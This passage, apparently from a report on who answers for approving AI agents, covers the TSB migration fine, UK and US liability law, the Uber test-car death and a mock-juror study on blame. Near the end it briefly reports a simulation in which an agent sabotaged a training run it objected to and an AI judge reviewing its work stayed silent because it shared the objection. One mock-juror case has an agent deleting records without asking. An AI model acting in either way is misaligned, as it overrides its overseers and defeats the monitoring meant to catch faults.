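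On April 4, 2018, SABIS asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready. Three did so by the next day, and SABIS then wrote to Abarca that the platform was ready for migration. A few tests remained, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. The last supplier replied on April 10. All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests. SABIS did not pass the confirmations directly to TSB at the time, and Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically.

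Abarca signed an attestation for the board on April 17. In the only paragraph about SABIS, Abarca reported that it would have met its obligations in time and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The rest was identical to the other executives' attestations. The memo recommending the migration was 972 pages long and would have taken a director more than 32 hours to read at two minutes a page. The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

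TSB moved its systems over the weekend of April 20–22. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The bank could not realistically return to Lloyds's platform. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until that December to resolve it. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. The Bank of England reports that the PRA and FCA fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022.

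The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023. It found that he had relied too heavily on SABIS's confirmation without investigating or challenging it, and had not made sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after the earlier faults. The confirmation was partly a statement of "good intention or expectations", when Abarca needed facts about completed work. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set the penalty at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it by 30% because he settled.

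Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested these findings. Problems with configuration, capacity and coding directly caused the failure. The PRA concluded that Abarca's failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but its notice does not show that a better letter from SABIS would have exposed those problems. A manager can therefore be penalised for a poor inquiry even if a good one might have missed the fault. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the PRA based its case on Abarca's own conduct, so the case does not establish when a senior manager is liable for subordinates' failings.

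### Relying on a vendor's word about an agent

A bank that buys an agent depends on a chain of suppliers much as TSB did, including a model developer it may never deal with. If the vendor writes, "We are confident that the agent will be ready to handle payment disputes by March 1," that is a forecast, like SABIS's letter. The approver needs a statement such as, "On February 10 we tested version 4.2 on 2,000 past disputes. It decided 46 wrongly. We have not yet tested disputes over foreign payments."

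The approver should ask what the model developer confirmed and on what conditions, and get an updated statement after the last tests. If the agent has failed in a small trial, the vendor should explain what it changed. The approver should also attach the vendor's letter to the sign-off, because colleagues who see only "the vendor has confirmed readiness" cannot tell that some tests are unfinished.

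O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA sees a similar danger across the industry. An independent certificate could help. In the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds propose a voluntary scheme in which qualified assessors would test AI suppliers against agreed standards. Regulators could accept a certificate as evidence of basic checks, but each firm would remain responsible for managing the risks of its own use. A certificate might show that a model resists common attacks, but not whether a particular bank had given its agent access to the wrong accounts.

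### Senior managers and autonomous AI

In July 2026, Sheldon Mills published a review of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board had requested. Mills distinguishes five human roles: using AI as a tool, working alongside it, taking its recommendations, authorizing actions it has prepared, and only monitoring it while it acts within set limits. He concludes that the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three, but is harder to apply when the person authorizes prepared actions, and harder still when the person only monitors. The senior manager remains accountable in every case, but may struggle to show meaningful control.

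If a bank's agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, the responsible manager cannot consider each one, so the manager's reasonable steps would have to be mostly tests, limits and alerts. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify what it expects and ensure that firms keep testing systems after launch, detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds, and respond.

Mills also defends personal accountability. A firm racing to adopt AI might put growth above everything else and accept fines, but a manager who could lose their career has a reason to object. The firms that responded to the review wanted to know what would count as reasonable steps, and none wanted to change who is accountable.

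In a plan the Treasury published eight days after the review, Rees and Dhawan similarly ask regulators to consider giving joined-up information on how existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime, apply to common uses of agents. The two are the government's independent "AI Champions" for financial services, but both also hold senior technology jobs at banks that would benefit from a clear standard.

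In July, the law firm Freshfields expected the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need. Lawyers at other firms have identified questions that such guidance should answer. Addleshaw Goddard asks about a senior manager who approved a tool but was not responsible for its later performance. HCR Law asks whether a manager may decide about a tool knowing only its general premise and features.

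The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed in October with examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought these did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms and technology providers. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. A manager therefore cannot blame the agent and still has to judge how much checking is enough.

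### When an American executive can be guilty without knowing

The United States has no equivalent regime for companies in general. But under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of certain crimes without taking part in them or intending them.

John Park, the defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975), was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors warned the company about rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and found more in Baltimore the following year. Park consulted a vice president, who said the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and still found rodents. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250.

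The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defense. Park had that power, and the earlier trouble in Philadelphia had given him reason to doubt his subordinates' assurances.

The punishment can be more severe than Park's. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. But the doctrine applies mainly to laws that protect public health and do not require intent, such as food and drug law. It would not make Keller criminally liable for the wrong refunds her agent paid, but it could apply to the president of a food company whose agent turns off a warehouse's refrigerators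 and then ships the spoiled food.

### The duty to respond to warnings

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf. *In re Caremark* (1996) established that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them. Under later decisions, directors are liable if they made no such effort, or if they had a system and consciously ignored its reports. Carelessness alone does not make them liable, and few of these claims succeed.

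A Delaware judge extended the duty of oversight to officers in January 2023. McDonald's shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge ruled that officers must also watch for serious problems, normally within their own area, and report them upward. The suit later ended without a finding that Fairhurst was liable.

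The legal risk to an officer who approves an agent comes mostly after launch. Suppose an insurer's chief operating officer receives three reports that an agent is sending medical records to the wrong customers, tells nobody, and leaves it running. Shareholders could argue that the officer acted in bad faith. They would have a much weaker case against an officer who read the test results, approved the agent and turned out to be wrong. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty of oversight to ordinary business risks. In 2022, a judge dismissed a claim that the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, had failed to oversee its cybersecurity.

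### Accepting a risk and concealing one

SolarWinds was also a defendant in the best-known American case against a security chief. In 2020, the company discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in its software updates, an attack known as Sunburst. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The SEC alleged that they had misled investors about the company's security weaknesses and about its response to the attack, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (2025).

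A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) explains that the judge allowed only narrow fraud claims about certain cybersecurity disclosures to continue. The main claim concerned a statement on SolarWinds's website about its security practices. The parties announced a settlement in July 2025, but the SEC permanently dropped the case in November. In return, SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees, according to Freshfields.

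No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said that it dismissed the case at its own discretion and that the dismissal does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Another security chief therefore cannot use the outcome as a legal defense.

Industry leaders had feared that the case would discourage security chiefs from recording weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. The fear was understandable, because the SEC used internal documents as evidence. But the fraud claims that survived depended on what investors could read about the company's security, not on Brown having accepted a risk. An approver who lets an agent run for a month without a spending limit and records the reason may be making a bad decision, but isn't deceiving anyone. If the company then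 tells customers that every agent has a spending limit, the record becomes evidence that it misled them.

Prosecutors charged Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, with concealing a data breach, not with approving weak security. In 2016, hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers while federal regulators were investigating the company's security. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign a false statement that they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

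### Whether to name one person

If six people approve an agent together, each may assume that another has read the test results. A single named approver has a reason to ask questions before signing, and a regulator or a board knows whom to question afterwards. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, the great majority of firms surveyed said the Senior Managers Regime had improved behavior, although they were answering their own regulator.

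Naming an accountable manager does not guarantee that the manager will ask good questions. At TSB, Abarca had been personally accountable since the regime began and still accepted SABIS's letter without challenging it enough. But when a manager's questions do prevent a failure, that rarely makes the news, so nobody can count the failures that named managers have prevented.

A company can make someone accountable who has no power over the result. Suppose a sales director wants an agent running by Monday and asks a compliance analyst to sign the approval. The analyst cannot delay the launch, change the agent's design or spend $15,000 on tighter permissions. If the agent fails, the analyst may become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The sales director has less reason to worry about the risk because somebody else has signed for it.

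This is a strong argument against naming the analyst, but not against naming the sales director. The person who accepts a risk should be the one who can pay to reduce it. If a security chief asks for the $15,000 and the finance director refuses, the finance director should sign for the risk that remains. A deployer can't give its approver full control over an agent's design, because the vendor and the model developer made most of the design choices, but it can at least let the approver limit what the agent may access or refuse to deploy it.

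### When a penalty would be fair

Punishing an approver for a bad decision is fair only if they had the authority, information and time to make a good one. By these standards, the PRA had a reasonable case against Abarca, but a company would not have one for punishing the analyst.

| What the approver needs | Abarca at TSB | The analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse, delay or set conditions, and a budget for safeguards | He managed the migration and had already helped to postpone it once. | The analyst can do none of these things. |
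| Test results, known faults, a list of what the agent can reach, and access to people who can explain them | He knew that some tests were unfinished and could have asked for the suppliers' confirmations. | The analyst has seen only the vendor's brochure. |
| Time to read the evidence, ask questions and have someone repeat a test | He had 12 days between SABIS's letter and his attestation. | The form arrived on Friday for a launch on Monday. |

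The signer's authority over the agent has to continue after launch. If Keller can approve the refund agent but needs the chief executive's permission to stop it, the chief executive should answer for any delay. If Keller moves to another job and her successor signs a new approval, Keller should still answer for what she approved, but not for a tool that somebody connected to the agent six months after she left.

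Keller needs to understand what the agent can do, how it failed in testing and what would stop it, but she does not need to be an engineer to approve it. If she cannot judge these things herself, the company should give her an adviser who does not report to the team that built the agent.

An approver needs enough time to get answers before signing. If the vendor needs a week to repeat a test and the form arrives two days before launch, the approver must either sign without the result or delay the project. A company that wants a real decision has to make that delay acceptable, for example by scheduling the approval at least two weeks before launch and promising in writing that nobody will be penalized for refusing to sign.

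## Whom people blame after a failure

People often assign blame for a failure before anyone has established who could have prevented it. When many people contribute to a decision, it can seem that nobody is responsible for it, which is known as the problem of many hands. A sign-off can turn this into a moral crumple zone, where one person takes most of the blame, because it puts that person's name on a decision that many people made.

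### Many hands and moral crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials shape a policy, each can say that their part was small, that they relied on others, or that someone else would have done the same. Like Bovens, Thompson favored judging each official individually rather than concluding that nobody is responsible.

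Madeleine Elish wrote in 2019 about the "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Public discussion concentrated on the pilots' errors, although years of automated flying had given them little practice at handling a plane in such conditions.

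Many hands are more likely to hide responsibility when harm builds up slowly with nobody present, as when an agent rejects valid claims for months. A moral crumple zone is more likely when one person was at the controls, had a duty to step in and broke a clear rule. That person's mistake is easy to describe and may be on video. The company's mistakes are harder to understand because they involve software and decisions made months earlier.

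Suppose a city uses an agent to process housing benefit claims, and the agent wrongly closes 300 of them. The vendor had set it to close any claim if the applicant did not answer a letter. The IT department had connected it to an old list of addresses, and the finance director had cut the staff who used to check closures. Each can blame the others. An office manager had signed the agent's approval without knowing about the addresses or having any say over staffing. A reporter who asks who approved the agent gets only the manager's name. The signature makes the manager much easier to find than anyone else, though it doesn't change who caused the harm.

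### The Uber test-car death

Both problems appeared in the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The board found that Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The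 board voted 3–0 that her distraction was the probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

The NTSB also found that Uber's own choices had contributed to the crash or made the tests more dangerous:

- Uber's software did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and each time it ignored where she had been before.
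- When the software recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it held off braking for a second in case of a false alarm and relied on the driver to act.
- Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during self-driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the built-in system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.
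- About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars, which allowed it to run more of them.
- Uber filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the video.

Uber had reason to expect distracted drivers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and received a reward for her performance in late 2017. The NTSB cited research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

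Robert Sumwalt, chairman of the NTSB, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its top priority. He described the failings of the software and the driver as symptoms of that problem, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*.

### Why only the driver faced charges

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before. To avoid a conflict of interest, Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighboring Yavapai County, reviewed the case. Polk (2019) concluded in a letter of March 4 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk's office gave no further explanation.

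Polk's reasons for not charging Uber can only be inferred. Negligent homicide in Arizona requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and a prosecutor would have had to find one among the separate decisions of many employees. Uber may also not have broken any specific safety rule, because Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing, and no federal standard required the braking system that Uber had switched off. Polk also made the decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its report.

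Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". That question concerned only Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. If she completes probation, the court could reduce her conviction from a felony to a misdemeanor. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test program, according to Fortune (2019).

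Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She knew that Uber banned phones, and she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. The question in the law journal article is whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Given the NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds, it seems more useful to ask whether anyone could stay attentive for a whole shift in a car that almost always drove itself correctly.

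The driver's distraction explains why she did not brake, but not why one distracted person was enough to cause a death. The NTSB attributed that to Uber's decisions, which it described as the company's rather than any particular manager's. If someone had signed an approval for the switch to one driver per car, investigators would have had somebody to question. But if a junior employee had signed it on a director's orders, they could also have had a second person to blame instead of the director.

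### How mock jurors divided the blame

Other research on whether people blame the human or the machine is mixed. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that Awad and colleagues found less blame for an automated driver than for a human one when both made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues found more. Nguyen and Xu's own experiment with their colleagues, from November 2026, tested what people do with the blame they have given an AI system when they learn that it cannot be legally at fault.

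In the study, 199 American adults recruited online acted as mock jurors. After learning a simplified version of the test for negligence, each judged two of four invented cases in which a victim had lost $100,000. The study's "deployer" is an AI company that both builds and runs the system. Its "user", who puts the system to work, is the closest match for what this report calls a deployer, such as PocketOS.

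One case resembles the PocketOS deletion. The owner of an electronics store shares a web server with a restaurant owner and promises to manage it, but doesn't label the files and ignores two emails recommending free backups. The restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix a slow website, without mentioning the store's data. The agent finds the server full and assumes that order records more than a week old no longer matter. It deletes them without asking, and most of them belong to the store.

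Participants in the experiment first divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the AI system was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could revise them.

In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. They did so in 37% of judgments about the deleted data, but in only about 10% of those about a diet plan, where the AI's advice was safe. One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault for the deletion and would not blame the AI company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved". Another gave the agent 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed that.

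Once participants had to leave out the AI system, they assigned an average of 41.2% of the fault for the deletion to the store owner and the other 58.8% to the AI company and the restaurant owner combined. The researchers had written the case to suggest 50% for the store owner and 25% for the AI company. In one group, the AI company's share was between 25% and 50% in 25 of 46 judgments.

### Where the AI system's share went

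Three participants started with identical answers about a different case, in which an AI system leaked an author's manuscript. They then moved the AI system's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
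| Participant C's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The researchers measured these shifts in two ways. For the broad measure, they assumed that the AI company should take over the AI system's whole share of the blame, much as an employer answers for an employee. Participant A gave the company the whole share, while B and C moved some of it to the victim and the user, as happened in 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system.

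The narrow measure is based on the assumption that people should divide the AI system's share among the others in proportion to the fault they had already given them. Participant B did this. The AI company had 40 of the remaining 85 points, so it received 47% of the AI system's share. Only judgments like C's count as a shift on this measure, and they made up 27%.

The lower figure is better evidence that people redirect blame, because B did not change how the victim, the company and the user compared with one another. The higher figure depends on the view that the AI company should absorb everything, which Nguyen and colleagues do not fully endorse. In most judgments, people did not blame the AI system. The shifts make up about 18% of all 389 judgments on the broad measure and 7% on the narrow one.

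On the narrow measure, participants shifted blame to the user alone in 13 judgments, to the victim alone in 10, and to both in 3. The shift towards the user fits Elish's account, since the user was working with the machine. But participants shifted blame to victims almost as often, which a theory about operators does not explain.

The experiment may not predict what real juries do. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and each read one paragraph about a case and decided alone, whereas jurors listen to lawyers argue and then deliberate. The researchers told every participant to leave out the AI system, so they had no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers anyway when reconsidering them. None of the cases included an approver, so the results cannot show whether people blame the person who signs off.

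### A proposal to protect victims

In the third phase, the researchers tested whether jurors would adjust the facts to get a victim paid. If a victim can collect everything from any company that is at least 1% at fault, a sympathetic juror might raise a company's share of the fault from 0% to 1%. Such changes were rare. After participants learned about such a threshold, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in a comparison group that had not. People who crossed a threshold tended to offer a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money. One participant cut a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to recover something, and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation.

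Nguyen and colleagues propose that American legislators impose joint and several liability on parties that together cause harm by deploying or using generative AI without reasonable care. They want to keep victims from losing compensation when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay. The researchers note that Nevada and Oregon, which usually apply proportionate liability, already make exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

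The proposal would not help when jurors shift blame only to the victim, as happened in 23 judgments on the broad measure. It also would not apply to an AI company that jurors considered blameless. The researchers accept that it could burden small developers. It could also burden deployers, because a victim could choose to collect the AI company's share from them.

Few judgments crossed the threshold, but that is weaker evidence than it seems that jurors would apply such a rule honestly. Learning about joint and several liability raised the share of judgments on the victim's side of the threshold by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, but the margin of error ranged from a 6.4-point fall to a 7.5-point rise.

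### Whether sign-offs shift blame by design

Companies seldom write down that they want a signature to protect someone other than the signer, so their intentions are hard to prove. It is easier to look at what else they changed when they introduced it. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's ban on phones was one item in a policy booklet. Afterwards, Uber had each driver sign the ban separately, which makes it easier to dismiss or prosecute a driver who breaks it. But Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The signatures alone would have made drivers easier to blame without making the cars much safer.

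Dan Davies, an economist and former bank analyst, describes a related problem, the "accountability sink", in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). An organization creates one when it hands a decision to a rule or process, so that the employee who hears a complaint cannot change the decision and the complaint never reaches anyone who can. An airline might do this by giving gate staff a rebooking policy and no power to make exceptions. A fixed rule can be useful, for example by preventing staff from favoring their friends, but the organization may not find out when the rule is wrong.

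An agent can easily become an accountability sink. If the city's staff can tell claimants only that "the system" closed their claims, the city may take months to discover that its addresses are out of date. The office manager's signature puts a person behind the agent's decisions, but this solves the problem only if complaints reach the manager and the manager can change the agent. Otherwise, claimants can't reach anyone able to correct the agent while it is running, though the city can still blame the manager once a newspaper finds out.

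An auditor can often tell from a company's records whether an approval informed the decision or only supplied a name:

| What to check | The approval informed the decision | The approval only supplied a name |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The approver signed before the company announced the launch. | The company had already announced the launch date. |
| Questions | The file contains the approver's questions and the answers. | The file contains only a signature. |
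| Changes | The team changed or delayed some proposals because of a question. | Every proposal went through exactly as written. |
| Evidence | Someone outside the team supplied at least one test or report. | The team wrote everything the approver read. |
| Other names | The form lists who decided on budget, staffing and access. | The approver's name is the only one. |
| Complaints | They reach the approver, who can stop the agent. | They go to staff who can't change anything. |

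None of these signs is conclusive. A careful team may submit proposals that need no changes, and a company that expects an audit could add a few questions to the file afterwards. Outside evidence is probably the most informative sign, because it can reveal something the team missed. DeBardeleben similarly argues that an AI system checking another needs different information or a different task. In one of Anthropic's simulations, an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and the AI judge reviewing its work did not report this because it shared the objection. Even a human approver with no such objection will miss whatever the team left out if they read only the team's summary.

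### The case for naming someone anyway

Defenders of sign-offs can reply that without a named approver, nobody has a personal reason to ask questions before the launch. Removing the name would protect the office manager from unfair blame, but it might also leave nobody with a reason to ask where the agent got its addresses, which could be worse for the 300 claimants.

Uber's test program gives this reply some support. When the company removed the second employee from its cars, it had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. A manager with that job would have had a strong reason to ask what would happen if the remaining driver stopped watching.

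Before the crash, Uber had made its head of operations responsible for safety, even though that person had no experience in safety management. Uber called the switch to one driver per car an operational decision, so the manager who should have questioned its safety was presumably also responsible for the operation that benefited from it. After the crash, Uber set up a safety department independent of the teams developing and testing the cars, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing.

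The city could likewise keep a named approver but choose someone with the power to restore the staff who checked closures. The form could also record that the vendor set the rule for closing claims, the IT department chose the address list, and the finance director cut the staff checks on closures. A reporter asking who was responsible for the 300 closures would then learn what each had decided, and the approver would have seen all three decisions together before signing.
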